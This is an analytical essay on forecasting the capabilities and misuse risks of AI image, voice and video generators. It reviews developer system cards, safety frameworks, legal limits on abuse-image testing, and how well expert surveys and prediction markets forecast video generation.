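A safeguard score measures a product as the developer runs it. A forecaster also needs to know what the model could do without safeguards, because an open-weights model that lacks them may soon be as capable.

Suppose an older generator makes clips that deceive 30 per cent of viewers, and its safeguards miss 2 per cent of forbidden requests. A newer generator's clips deceive 60 per cent, but its safeguards miss only 1 per cent. Out of 1,000 forbidden requests, the older generator delivers 20 clips and the newer one 10. If a different person sees each clip, both generators deceive six people, even though the failure rate in the newer one's system card is half as high. Without safeguards, the older generator would deceive 300 people and the newer one 600.

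The Veo 3 report comes closest to describing a dangerous capability. Google tested whether the model could help with cybersecurity attacks, raise money through viral videos or produce training material for harmful robots, and found little evidence that it could. The one notable capability was turning a still picture into "quite good deep-fakes". Google judged these worse than the output of specialised deepfake tools and harder to control, especially the speech.

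Google's comparison of Veo 3 with specialised deepfake tools is useful because it shows what the new model adds to what a forger already has. But Google does not report how many people judged the deepfakes, which tools it used, or how often viewers accepted the results as real. A forecaster therefore cannot tell whether Veo 3 was close to matching those tools or far behind.

Outsiders can track the weaknesses that Google cited as reasons for reassurance. Veo 3 was poor at generating text, made small visual mistakes, and tended to produce cinematic footage with dramatic camera angles, which made a realistic coercive video difficult. About a year later, Google DeepMind still listed accurate text as a weakness of Gemini Omni Flash. Speech had also been a limitation of Veo 3, but the new model could edit a video to change what a person says, a capability that Google was holding back. The two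 reports describe different kinds of control over speech, so they don't establish a measured trend, but a bank tracking these weaknesses would have had reason to reconsider video identity checks.

OpenAI acknowledges in the Images 2.5 card that the model's greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes without safeguards, but the card does not measure how much more convincing they would be. The card does report tests of biological and cybersecurity knowledge, which OpenAI adapted from language-model tests by having the image models write their reasoning and answers inside a picture. Neither model reached the company's "High" threshold, but OpenAI applied biological safeguards as a precaution.

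Google's image model cards have a similar gap. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) gives detailed Elo ratings for quality. The model scored 1,129 on visual quality and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, scored 929, so raters would be expected to prefer the newer model's pictures 76 per cent of the time. The closest measure to impersonation is probably "character editing", in which the new model led by 97 points. Like Arena's scores, though, these ratings measure which pictures people prefer, not whether the pictures would deceive them.

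For severe risks, Google DeepMind relied on tests of another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It argued that Flash Image was unlikely to reach any danger threshold because the more capable Pro model had not. This is reasonable for knowledge of weapons or hacking, but it does not help with likeness, because a model that answers in text can be better at reasoning and still be unable to draw a face. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers to the earlier Gemini 3 Pro card for its evaluation approach.

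A developer could measure impersonation directly with volunteers who consent to the use of their face and voice. Testers would use the model without its safeguards, and the volunteers' friends and relatives would judge a mixture of real and generated recordings. For comparison, they would also judge output from the best free tool. The developer would need to report the hit rate, the false alarm rate, and the number of attempts and amount of time each forgery took.

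Publishing such results could attract forgers if a model scores high for deception. The developer could instead give the figures privately to banks, platforms and police before release, and publish them once similar tools were available. A developer might also reasonably argue against publication because its safeguards determine what users can do with the product. Safeguard scores are better evidence than these results of the harm a particular service will cause.

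### Thresholds and the decision to release

Safety frameworks, which are a developer's rules for managing severe risks, could require such tests by setting thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework once came close to doing this for generative media. When OpenAI released Sora in December 2024, it tracked four types of risk. It found no evidence of significant risk from Sora in three of them: cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It recognised a potential risk in the fourth, persuasion, including impersonation, misinformation and manipulation of victims by fraudsters. Sora's system card described safeguards but did not rate Sora on the framework's risk scale.

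OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025 and said it would manage the risk through usage policies and investigations of misuse. The revised framework focuses on severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Sora 2 card from September 2025 does not mention the framework. A year later, OpenAI listed only three tracked categories in the Images 2.5 card: biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

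The change has a sensible rationale, since a framework for catastrophes may work better if it does not also cover every kind of fraud and harassment, and usage policies can address smaller harms. Most harm from deepfakes falls on one victim or family at a time, so it would rarely meet the new definition however common it became. But OpenAI no longer has a persuasion threshold that would require it to measure each new generator in the same way, which is a disadvantage for forecasting.

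In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, with a threshold for models that could be misused to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The threshold concerns what happens during people's interactions with a model, so it suits a persuasive chatbot better than a video generator. A criminal who uses a cloned voice on the telephone does the manipulating and uses the model only to sound like someone else. A generator could therefore become an excellent tool for impersonation without approaching this threshold.

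The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess. The others are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and offensive cyber capability. OpenAI and Google have signed the code. Its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk, which the EU's AI Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the earlier estimate, the largest training stage of Meta's *Movie Gen* took about a tenth of that. A specialised video or voice generator could therefore easily fall outside the safety chapter, although the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. A generator built into a large general-purpose model is more likely to exceed the threshold.

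Even where a framework applies, outsiders can rarely tell what result would delay a release. The Sora, Sora 2 and Images 2.5 cards give no failure rate that would have stopped OpenAI from releasing the models. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. Ekō reports that a safety committee can also pause unsafe releases, under conditions that state attorneys general attached to the company's 2025 restructuring.

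According to Google's Veo report, the company's Responsibility and Safety Council reviews the results and makes the release decision. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an outside summary of the company's rules, says that an internal body must approve a written safety case before Google DeepMind can deploy a model widely. A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case that included an impersonation test could also serve as a warning if the developer shared it in time.

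Public model cards usually arrive too late for forecasting before release. The Sora and Sora 2 cards have the same dates as the product launches, so they give outsiders no lead time for the models themselves. Cards can also change after publication. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* shows that the company updated the Gemini Omni Flash card on 27 August 2026, three months after first publishing it. Forecasters who want to compare claims over time should keep a copy of each version.

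### Why developers cannot freely test for child abuse imagery

Most tests of a dangerous capability start by trying to make the model demonstrate it, but for child sexual abuse imagery, a successful test can be a crime. In Britain, generating an indecent image of a child that looks like a photograph counts as making one, even if no real child appears in it, and good intentions are not a general defence. US federal law has no general exemption for safety testing either. Storing the images for graders or sending them to an outside expert can create further offences.

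Developers therefore test indirectly whether a model can generate child sexual abuse material. They search the training data for known abuse images and check whether filters recognise children and sexual content separately. OpenAI says its red teaming follows recommendations from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, and complies with legal restrictions. For Sora, it built a classifier to identify people under 18 and tested it on nearly 5,000 images.

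The classifier recognised 97.9 per cent of 1,589 realistic pictures of children, missing 34. It also classified 31 per cent of drawings and other fictional images of children as real children, although OpenAI's policy did not require it to reject such images. It mistook 36 of 1,370 realistic pictures of adults for children, an accuracy of 97.4 per cent. The card lists this accuracy as 99.28 per cent and appears to have swapped it with the result for fictional adults.

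These results show how well a filter recognises age, but not whether the model behind it can produce abuse images, how often it would succeed, or whether a small amount of further training would make it easier. Those are the important facts about an open-weights model. Cleaning the training data does not guarantee that a model cannot produce such images, because diffusion models can combine concepts they learned separately.

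Britain has created a legal route for direct testing, which the government introduced in November 2025 as an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. Ministers can authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can generate child sexual abuse images, without the testers committing the offences that would usually apply. The amendment also covers testing for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The government planned to work with experts on rules to keep the material secure and protect testers' wellbeing.

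This could make it possible to measure an unknown capability before release, which matters most when a developer is about to publish weights that it cannot recall. But testing is permitted rather than required, although the children's charity NSPCC wanted it to be compulsory. A British authorisation also does not protect a developer from other countries' laws, so a company in California could not assume that its own staff may repeat the test there.

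### What developers foresaw, and what users found

OpenAI saw a danger in Voice Engine, a model that can imitate a voice from a 15-second recording, and limited access in advance. In its spring 2024 announcement, quoted by FlowingData (2024), OpenAI dated the model's development to late 2022 and said it was being cautious because synthetic voices could be misused. It was already using the model for the preset voices in ChatGPT. In June, OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) still left open whether the company would ever deploy it widely.

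OpenAI had known about its voice-cloning capability for more than a year before it told the public. By then, other companies were selling cheap voice cloning, so its restraint did little to delay wide access. The announcement's one practical warning was that banks should phase out voice authentication. That advice was useful because it named who should act and what they should change, though it would have been more useful in early 2023.

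Google made a similar choice in May 2026. It released Gemini Omni Flash but withheld general speech editing while it studied how to offer it responsibly, according to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* (2026). The article also describes the ten-second limit on clips as a deployment decision, not a constraint of the model. Outsiders who judge a developer's capabilities by its product can therefore underestimate them. Announcements that a feature is being withheld are one of the few public signs of the difference between what a developer can do and what it releases. Rivals may release the same capability without waiting.

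The Sora 2 team learned from internal use that people wanted to put themselves and their friends into generated videos. Thomas Dimson, an engineering lead, recalls in the interview with Sequoia Capital that he "didn't think it would work at all". Once the team had a working version, its members made videos almost entirely of each other. Sahai says they were still doing this a week later, which persuaded them that the feature mattered.

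The product team started its main push around 4 July 2025 and released the app on 30 September. OpenAI says the Sora team first tried the feature several months before launch, while the rest of the company received the app only a week before the public did. Internal use thus gave OpenAI perhaps two or three months' notice of what users would like. OpenAI also had an earlier clue, because its image generator had become popular partly because people could put themselves into its pictures, as Sahai notes.

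Colleagues are a poor sample for predicting abuse because they know each other, can object in person and may lose their jobs if they humiliate someone. OpenAI did anticipate the danger of misused likenesses. At launch, it blocked text requests for videos of public figures and allowed other real people to appear only if they had recorded themselves and given consent.

Six weeks after the launch, Barrington (2025), who studies deepfakes at Berkeley, called the measures against impersonation weak in *Generative AI is Neither Too Unprecedented Nor Too New to Regulate* and wrote that users had made thousands of deepfakes of real people, some without consent. The article does not count those made without consent separately, so readers cannot tell from it how far the safeguards fell short of the results in the system card. It does suggest that OpenAI was better at identifying the type of abuse than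 at preventing it.

A user appears to have found a danger in ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 before the developer acted on it. According to press reports in February 2026, the Chinese technology reviewer Pan Tianhong uploaded a photograph of himself without a recording of his voice, and the model generated a video with a voice very similar to his. ByteDance then suspended the feature that produced a voice from a person's photograph.

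The model may have learned Pan's face and voice together from the many online videos he had appeared in, so the result does not prove that it can work out anyone's voice from their face. A face gives some clues to age and sex, but few to accent or habits of speech. If the model did learn from Pan's videos, the danger is mainly to people with a lot of public footage, such as politicians, actors and popular video makers. Testers could check which explanation is right by repeating the test with consenting volunteers, including some who have never published a recording.

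The press reports do not show whether ByteDance's testers missed the effect or noticed it and considered it acceptable. Testers could easily miss it if they checked photographs for misuse of faces and recordings for misuse of voices, but never checked whether the model could produce a voice from a face or a face from a voice. The number of combinations to check grows quickly with the number of input types. A generator that accepts text, images, audio and video, as Gemini Omni Flash does, has 15 possible combinations, and testers have to consider what the model might add to each.

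## Capability forecasts by experts, surveys and prediction markets

Developers can test only generators that already exist, so anyone who wants a warning years ahead has to rely on human judgement. That judgement may come from an expert who names a date, a survey of AI researchers, or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. Many of the predicted dates have passed, so those forecasts can now be checked.

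### How to grade a capability forecast

A complete forecast specifies an event, a date and a probability, and any of the three can be wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance that a generator will make a realistic two-minute video by the end of June. If the first one appears in July, the date was wrong. If a two-minute video appears in May but half of its viewers call it unrealistic, the event was poorly defined, because people cannot agree on whether it has happened. The probability is wrong if it was too high or too low for the evidence. A single question rarely reveals this, because events correctly given an 80 per cent chance should still fail to happen one time in five.

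Graders often use the Brier score, which was introduced above as a measure for language models:

B = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The forecaster whose video arrived in July scores 0.64, the same as if it had arrived ten years late. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) deal with near misses by asking each person for three points and fitting a curve that gives a probability for every date. A grader can then see how likely the forecaster thought a July arrival was.

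### An expert and a crowd in September 2019

Hao Li, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California who also ran a company that made digital faces for films, showed a live deepfake of Vladimir Putin at an MIT conference on 18 September 2019. According to Axios' *Bogus Putin interview reveals a real deepfake threat* (2019), it would not have fooled anyone, because the false face stopped at the forehead and the mouth often looked wrong. Li still guessed that deepfakes would be perfect in two to three years, with "no way to tell if it's real or not", as MIT Technology Review (2019) reported.

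Two days later, Li told CNBC that ordinary people would be able to make "perfectly real" deepfakes in six to 12 months, which moved the midpoint of his forecast from 30 months to nine. A notice from his university, USC ICT's *Half A Year to a Year Away From ‘Perfectly Real’ Deepfakes* (2019), confirms the date of his statement.

According to Futurism's *Deepfake Pioneer*, Li cited the growing attention to deepfakes and the popularity of Zao, a Chinese face-swapping app, when CNBC asked what had changed. But Zao had come out on 30 August, and Li had already discussed it at the MIT conference, where he said he had recently expected it to be years before anyone could easily make deepfakes. Zao was good evidence against that forecast. It was much weaker evidence about when a perfect deepfake would exist, since MIT Technology Review called its results far from perfect. Li seems to have treated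 a jump in access as a sign of a jump in capability.

He also used "perfect" in more than one sense. At MIT he meant that nobody could tell a deepfake from a real video, and on CNBC he added that ordinary people would have the tools. His standard was stricter in October, when he said in WBUR's *Perfect Deepfake Tech Could Arrive Sooner Than Expected* (2019) that even the best possible algorithm could not distinguish a perfect deepfake from a real video. The table grades the end of each range against all three standards.

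| Standard | September 2020 (6 to 12 months) | September 2022 (2 to 3 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers cannot tell the best deepfakes from real video | Arguably met | Arguably met |
| Ordinary people can make deepfakes of that quality | Probably not met | Probably not met |
| The best possible algorithm cannot tell them apart | Very probably not met | Very probably not met |

The evidence on whether viewers can detect deepfakes is mixed because the deepfakes varied so much in quality. *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* cites 2020 research by Korshunov and Marcel in which people detected 71 per cent of lower-quality deepfakes but only 24 per cent of high-quality ones. In other studies, people wrongly suspected 25 to 40 per cent of genuine recordings. If Korshunov and Marcel's viewers suspected genuine videos at a similar rate, they suspected high-quality deepfakes no more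 often than real video.

*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* also gives Li some support. Participants watched five videos after a warning that at least one was a deepfake, and only 21.6 per cent picked out the single fake. But nearly half chose more than one video, and some of these participants may have included the fake among their choices.

Other fakes were much easier to catch. Participants in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* identified 83 per cent of the deepfakes in a set that researchers had used in 2021, and wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the real videos. So even if the best face swaps fooled viewers by 2020, deepfakes in general did not.

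Nobody can confirm that deepfakes meet the algorithm standard, because someone may later build a better detector. In *Is this real?*, one well-known detector scored close to chance on deepfake videos, while human viewers did rather well. The videos therefore contained clues that the detector missed, so one detector's failure is poor evidence that deepfakes are undetectable. In 2026, detectors could still identify most generated images, even in a collection that researchers had chosen for its realism. These were still images from newer generators, but the result makes it hard to believe that face-swapped videos had become undetectable by 2022.

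Both dates were too early by the standard Li gave WBUR, and his revision made the forecast worse. Even the shorter range looks reasonable if the best available clip only has to fool viewers. Li gave no probabilities, so there is no way to assess his confidence.

That same month, the forecasting website Metaculus asked a more precise question, *When will a generative model produce a realistic 2-minute video* (2019), which required the video to have a resolution of at least 256 by 256 pixels. Seventy-four people made forecasts before the question closed to new ones at the end of 2021. Their median date was 29 January 2023, and they gave a 50 per cent chance of it happening between June 2022 and the end of 2023.

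Sora appeared a few weeks after that period ended, and its clips were at most a minute long. Metaculus had still not resolved the question in August 2025, more than two and a half years after the median date. The forecasters' median date was clearly too early, but they had given a 25 per cent chance of arrival after 2023, so the miss is only weak evidence that they were overconfident.

The question also set requirements for both resolution and length, which progressed at different speeds. Each frame of a 4K clip from Kling 4.0 has over 100 times as many pixels as the question required, but the clip lasts 30 seconds, a quarter of the required length. A forecaster could have been right about resolution and still have given the wrong date.

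### What AI researchers expected

A survey does not rely on one person's judgement at one time. In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and received 352 responses, a 21 per cent response rate. Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022 with about 740 respondents, a 17 per cent response rate. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, from October 2023, which extended the sample to six publication venues, offered 50 dollars for taking part and received 2,778 responses, a 15 per cent response rate.

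Respondents to all three surveys estimated when particular tasks would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do them within a year if it chose to. Half gave the number of years until the chance of feasibility would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The others gave the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023 each person gave estimates for four of 39 tasks, producing around 250 responses per task. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

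The table shows six tasks. The four closest to generative media involved producing music, recorded speech or video, and the other two involved recognising pictures. The dates for 2016 and 2022 are medians from Scott Alexander's essay *Through a Glass Darkly*. For 2023, the table gives a year by which the combined forecast put the chance at 50 per cent or more.

| Task | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | Outcome by early 2023 |
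|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch a video of a scene and make a realistic video of it from a very different angle | 2026 | 2027 | By 2033 | Disputed; possibly met in 2021 |
| Read a text aloud so that an expert listener cannot tell the recording from a voice actor's | 2026 | 2027 | By 2033 | Not met |
| Compose and produce a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2026 | 2029 | By 2033 | Not met |
| Produce a song that experienced listeners cannot tell from a particular artist's | 2026 | 2027 | By 2028 | Not met |
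| Sort pictures of unfamiliar objects into classes | Mid-2020 | 2025 | By 2033 | Met in 2021 |
| Recognise an object in real scenes after seeing one labelled picture | 2024 | 2027 | By 2033 | Not met |

None of the surveys included a question about when a model would generate a convincing picture or video from a written description. That omission is understandable in 2016, but by October 2023 Stable Diffusion had been on home computers for more than a year, and the list still covered only songs, voices and new camera angles. Grace and colleagues had a good reason to keep the old tasks, since identical questions allow comparisons between years, but this meant respondents could not warn about capabilities missing from the list.

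The 2016 forecasts for the four generation tasks are also suspiciously alike. The median answer for each was exactly ten years, as it was for 15 of the survey's 32 tasks, including running a five-kilometre race and building any Lego set. Many respondents probably chose a round number to mean "hard but possible". Alexander points out that some of them worked on things like robot arms and may never have thought about the tasks they were asked about.

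The ten years ended in mid-2026. The new-angle video seems to have come early. The two song tasks are hard to grade. A song can be "good enough" for the Top 40 without charting, because chart positions also depend on marketing and the singer's fame. Imitating a particular artist is a better-defined task, but grading it would require a listening test with people who know the artist well. The median date for recorded speech was probably close, given how often people mistook cloned voices for real ones in the work by Barrington, Cooper and Farid. However, those people were not the expert listeners that the question required.

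Rethink Priorities' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* scored the experts' forecasts for all 32 tasks in February 2023. It allowed an extra year because a laboratory might need that long to carry out a feasible task. The experts had expected about nine of the tasks to be done by then, and the report counted ten. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.21. It would have been 0.26 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. Shuffling the dates between tasks gave 0.31, so the experts had some idea of which tasks would come first.

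For generative media alone, the score depends almost entirely on whether the new-angle video task counts as met. By Rethink Priorities' method, the experts had given each of the four generation tasks a 10 per cent chance of being met by the grading date. Their average Brier score is 0.21 if only the video task counts as met, and 0.01, which is nearly perfect, if none does.

The graders disagreed about that video. Alexander's table for the 2016 survey dates it to 2021, but his table for the 2022 survey lists the same task as not yet achieved. Rethink Priorities counts it as met, though its summary table labels it as a different task, "Generate video from a photograph". Graders also disagreed outside generative media. Zhang and colleagues counted beating professional players at Atari games as achieved in March 2020, while Alexander and Rethink Priorities both listed it as unmet three years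 later.

The form of the question also affected the answers. Respondents asked when there would be an even chance of a Top 40 song said ten years, but those asked for the probability within ten years said 27.5 per cent, which implies a later date. This effect varied by task: the two forms agreed for the new-angle video and the voice recording, while the probability form gave an earlier date for the imitation of a particular artist.

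To make outcomes easier to check, Zhang and colleagues asked 296 researchers in late 2019 when tasks would be achieved and made public, instead of when they would be feasible. This wording should produce later dates, because a laboratory might be able to do something and choose not to. The researchers still expected a Top 40 song sooner than those surveyed in 2016 had. The clearer wording did not prevent errors. The researchers' median date for beating people at Atari games was 2024, but by Zhang and colleagues' own count it happened five or six months after they answered.

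The 2022 respondents did worse, partly because they gave future dates for some tasks that AI had already done. They expected a computer to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although one had beaten champions in 2019. They expected AI to sort unfamiliar pictures in 2025, but Alexander dates this to 2021. If his 2021 date for the new-angle video is right, AI had already done that too. Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something that had already happened. Alexander tested this explanation with five tasks that ChatGPT achieved about three months after the survey, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

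By Alexander's count, nine of the 32 tasks were achieved earlier than the 2022 median forecast, eight of them before the date by which respondents gave a 10 per cent chance of success. This looks like serious overconfidence, though the evidence is weaker than eight separate surprises would be, because one product accounts for five of the nine tasks and three others were already done. Still, the respondents' ranges were far too narrow if a single release could prove so many of them wrong.

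Alexander suggests that people give the same comfortable number of years whenever someone asks. If so, the median date should have moved six years later over the six years between the two surveys, but it moved three years later. The media tasks fit his suggestion less well. Three of the four generation dates moved only one year later, and the date for the Top 40 song moved three, so respondents had mostly kept to their earlier dates.

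Among the 2023 respondents, those who gave a number of years put the even chance about two years sooner than before for the new-angle video and the voice recording, and about two and a half years sooner for the songs. Only the change for the video was statistically significant. The 2023 respondents answered after ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion had become widely known, so they may have been correcting for surprises that had already happened. Researchers who worked in industry were only 61 per cent as likely to respond as the average, so people with access to unreleased generators were probably underrepresented.

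### Betting on films and animals

Prediction markets produce a new forecast whenever someone trades. On Manifold, people bet play money on questions that other users write. A YES share pays one unit if the event happens, so a price of 0.66 implies a 66 per cent chance. Traders who think the price is wrong can profit by moving it, which should attract people who know more than the average survey respondent.

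In early 2023, Alexander asked on Manifold whether an AI would be able to produce a full-length film from a prompt by early 2028. The price rose from about 30 per cent to about 40 per cent after OpenAI showed Sora in February 2024, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024). Traders thus treated Sora as evidence that AI would meet the deadline, but still thought it more likely to miss it. On a similar question, Metaculus users expected AI feature films in 2030.

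By April 2026 the price was 26 per cent, lower than before Sora, although generators had gained sound, longer clips and steadier characters. Manifold's page for the film question shows heavy trading, with about 4,400 traders and a volume of 12 million units of play money. Several traders sold when OpenAI announced that it would withdraw Sora. Others replied that the company had closed an expensive product and might not have stopped its research. A business decision can therefore lower the price on a technical capability, which is reasonable if less money means slower progress.

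The wording doesn't set a clear standard of quality, since the film should be more or less comparable to a big-budget studio production but need only be "pretty good". Traders also disagreed about what counts as making a film "to a prompt". One asked how the question would resolve if a coding agent wrote the script, called separate video models and edited the results. Another thought this would count as long as a person spent only about 20 seconds on the prompt. Under a rival question about AI-made films, also on Manifold, a film doesn't count if a human stitches shots together or chooses the best one.

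The outcome could depend on how retries are treated. A 120-minute film consists of 240 clips of 30 seconds. If each clip has a 99 per cent chance of being acceptable, and errors are independent, the chance that all 240 are acceptable is 9 per cent. If software can recognise a bad clip and replace it once, the chance rises to 98 per cent. The story and the acting would still be obstacles, and an automated trader on the market gave them as reasons for putting the probability at only 12 to 15 per cent.

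A smaller market shows how much the outcome can depend on who judges it. Manifold's *Will AI generate realistic video of animal movement before 2025?* required a clip that viewers could not distinguish from five seconds of a real animal in action, such as a snake slithering or a whale jumping, and walking was not enough. A company could choose its best examples but needed more than one.

After Sora appeared, the price reached 93 per cent. The question's creator, who would also decide the outcome, told traders that none of Sora's clips met the standard and that 93 per cent seemed too high. The price was 66 per cent in September 2024 and, according to a later copy of the Manifold page, 48 per cent in mid-December. The market resolved NO at the end of the year. A forecaster using those three prices would have scored 0.86, 0.44 and 0.23, and only the last is better than the score from always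 forecasting 50 per cent.

These numbers rest on very few trades. Between the September and December snapshots, the number of traders rose from 63 to 66 and the total traded from 4,993 to 5,288 units. The price fell 18 percentage points while users bet only 295 units, less than the 1,000 units each new user received for joining. A platform that treated the September price as the considered view of a crowd would have given it too much weight.

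The December price probably included doubt about the judge as well as the technology. A trader who saw a 60 per cent chance of a good enough clip by the deadline, and an 80 per cent chance that the judge would accept it, would price the contract at 48 per cent. Someone who read that price as a forecast of the technology alone would underestimate the chance of a good enough clip by 12 points.

The successor market, Manifold's *Will AI generate realistic video of animal movement before 2026?*, set the deadline a year later. It drew 106 traders and also resolved NO, on 30 January 2026, after a long argument. One trader posted more than 20 links to Sora clips. The judge watched some of them and rejected a jumping whale because the clip was shorter than five seconds and a Dalmatian because its legs passed through solid objects. The judge also rejected a wildlife film made with Veo 3.1 because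 the animals mostly walked. A clip of a snake in a desert came closest to qualifying, but the judge thought the movement was too brief and too simple.

Traders also argued about novelty. After one pointed out that anyone could train a model to output a single real video of a dog, the judge added a rule to the first market that a model must not simply reproduce real footage. Outsiders rarely know what footage a developer used, so they cannot check this directly. One trader said the rule was impossible to satisfy if taken strictly. On 1 January 2026, after the deadline had passed, the judge said that most clips from Veo and Sora were probably novel enough and confirmed that the five-second minimum was strict. People who traded during 2025 did not have this guidance.

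Under the test described in the question, fewer than 10 per cent of casual but attentive viewers should suspect the one generated clip in a compilation of 20 presented as real. This was meant only as a rough guide, and the judge relied on personal inspection. Even real footage might have failed the test. In a study by Sarfraz and colleagues, viewers took about half of the genuine nature clips for generated video and missed most of the clips that Veo 3 had made from text. Those viewers knew that some clips were fake, which raises suspicion, and scenery is easier to generate than a leaping animal. Still, the NO resolution is much better evidence that nobody produced a clip that satisfied this judge than that generated animals could not deceive the public.

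### How the wider field did in 2025

Forecasters did better on questions with numerical answers. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience in the field, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
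|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

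The forecasters were almost exactly right on FrontierMath, somewhat too high on SWE-bench Verified, and too low on OSWorld and Cybench. Their errors on revenue and public concern were proportionally larger and went in opposite directions, so they did not consistently expect too much of AI. They were forecasting only a year ahead from a recent figure, while the surveyed researchers were forecasting events up to decades away, often with no agreed measure of current performance.

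None of these benchmarks measured generated pictures, sound or video. The closest question was whether OpenAI would raise its rating for persuasion, the risk category that had covered impersonation, from medium to high. The median forecaster gave this a 40 per cent chance. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, so the question was never answered. A forecast of a company's own rating can fail because the company changes its rules, even if the forecaster understands the technology well.

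Alexander cites a wider comparison by the forecaster Vasco Grilo, who examined 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. The site's forecasts beat a simple formula based on how often such events had happened before, but the margin was smaller for the 56 AI questions (0.88) than for all questions (1.25). AI may be harder to forecast, or Metaculus may have asked harder questions about it.

### Telling the errors apart

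Each kind of error needs a different correction. A forecaster whose dates have repeatedly been two years too early can move the next one later, or widen ranges that have been too narrow. Neither correction helps when the problem is how the forecast defined the capability, because the forecaster may have been right about the technology.

| Forecast | Date | Definition | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
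| Li, perfect deepfakes | Too early by the algorithm standard | Three meanings of "perfect" | No probability given |
| Metaculus, two-minute video | Median over two and a half years early | Quality and length tied together | A 25% chance left for after 2023 |
| 2016 survey, new-angle video | Five years late if met in 2021 | Graders disagree | Only 10% given to so early a date |
| 2022 survey, all tasks | Nine came early | Some tasks already achieved | Ranges far too narrow |
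| Manifold, animal video by the end of 2024 | Too early | One judge decides what looks real | 66% in September, but only one question |

The definition affects the other two columns. If the judge of the first animal market had accepted a clip, the September price would have scored 0.12 instead of 0.44, and the traders would have looked well informed. Analysts checking whether forecasters are overconfident should therefore exclude disputed questions or score them under both possible rulings.

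A better forecasting question about generative media would start from a published measurement. In the crisis-footage study described earlier, all five judges labelled 1.6 per cent of the open models' clips as real, compared with roughly 10 per cent for the closed models Kling and Seedance 2.0. Forecasters could estimate when an open model will reach 10 per cent on the same scenes, with new judges recruited in the same way. The result would not depend on one person's opinion.

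## The video advances of 2024 to 2026, reconstructed

After the crude clips of 2023, Sora surprised most people who saw it in February 2024. But Metaculus forecasters from 2019 to 2021 had expected a realistic two-minute video to arrive about a year before Sora did. To judge how foreseeable Sora was, it helps to list the public evidence by date and ask what a careful observer could have concluded at the time.

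### What was public before Sora

In April 2022, *Video Diffusion Models* reported the first results from diffusion models on video. That September, *Make-A-Video*, by Singer, Polyak and colleagues, described a system from Meta, and Google followed in October with *Imagen Video*. The table lists the main precursors, with Sora for comparison.

| Date | System | Clip length | Resolution | Visible faults |
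|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Make-A-Video (Meta) | 76 frames, a few seconds | 768 × 768 | Grainy; no multiple scenes |
| October 2022 | Imagen Video (Google) | 5.3 seconds | 1280 × 768 | Repeated movements, such as walking, lost coherence |
| December 2022 | Diffusion transformers | Still images only | Up to 512 × 512 | No movement and no text prompts |
| March 2023 | ModelScope (Alibaba), the Will Smith clip | About 2 seconds per clip | 256 × 256 | Face and spaghetti changed shape |
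| January 2024 | Lumiere (Google) | 5 seconds | 1024 × 1024 | One continuous shot only |
| 15 February 2024 | Sora preview (OpenAI) | Up to 60 seconds | Up to 1920 × 1080 | Objects appeared from nowhere; physics often wrong |

ModelScope was a free model with 1.7 billion parameters. Wang, Yuan and colleagues built it from Stable Diffusion and used 0.5 billion of the parameters for movement (*ModelScope Text-to-Video Technical Report*, 2023). The table lists the length and resolution of its videos as set in *FETV* (2023), a benchmark for video generators.

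The clip of the actor Will Smith eating spaghetti, which shaped the public's idea of AI video, was a poor guide to the state of the art. Hetzner (2024), in *AI just took another huge step*, recalls that a Futurism writer had called it "truly the stuff of nightmares". Google's Imagen Video was five months older than the clip and had 15 times as many pixels in each frame. But Google and Meta had not released their 2022 systems, as The Decoder reported at the time, whereas the clip was made with ModelScope, which anyone with a 16 GB graphics card could run. People who compared Sora with the clip were comparing a leading laboratory's best work with a hobbyist's, so part of the apparent jump was a difference in access.

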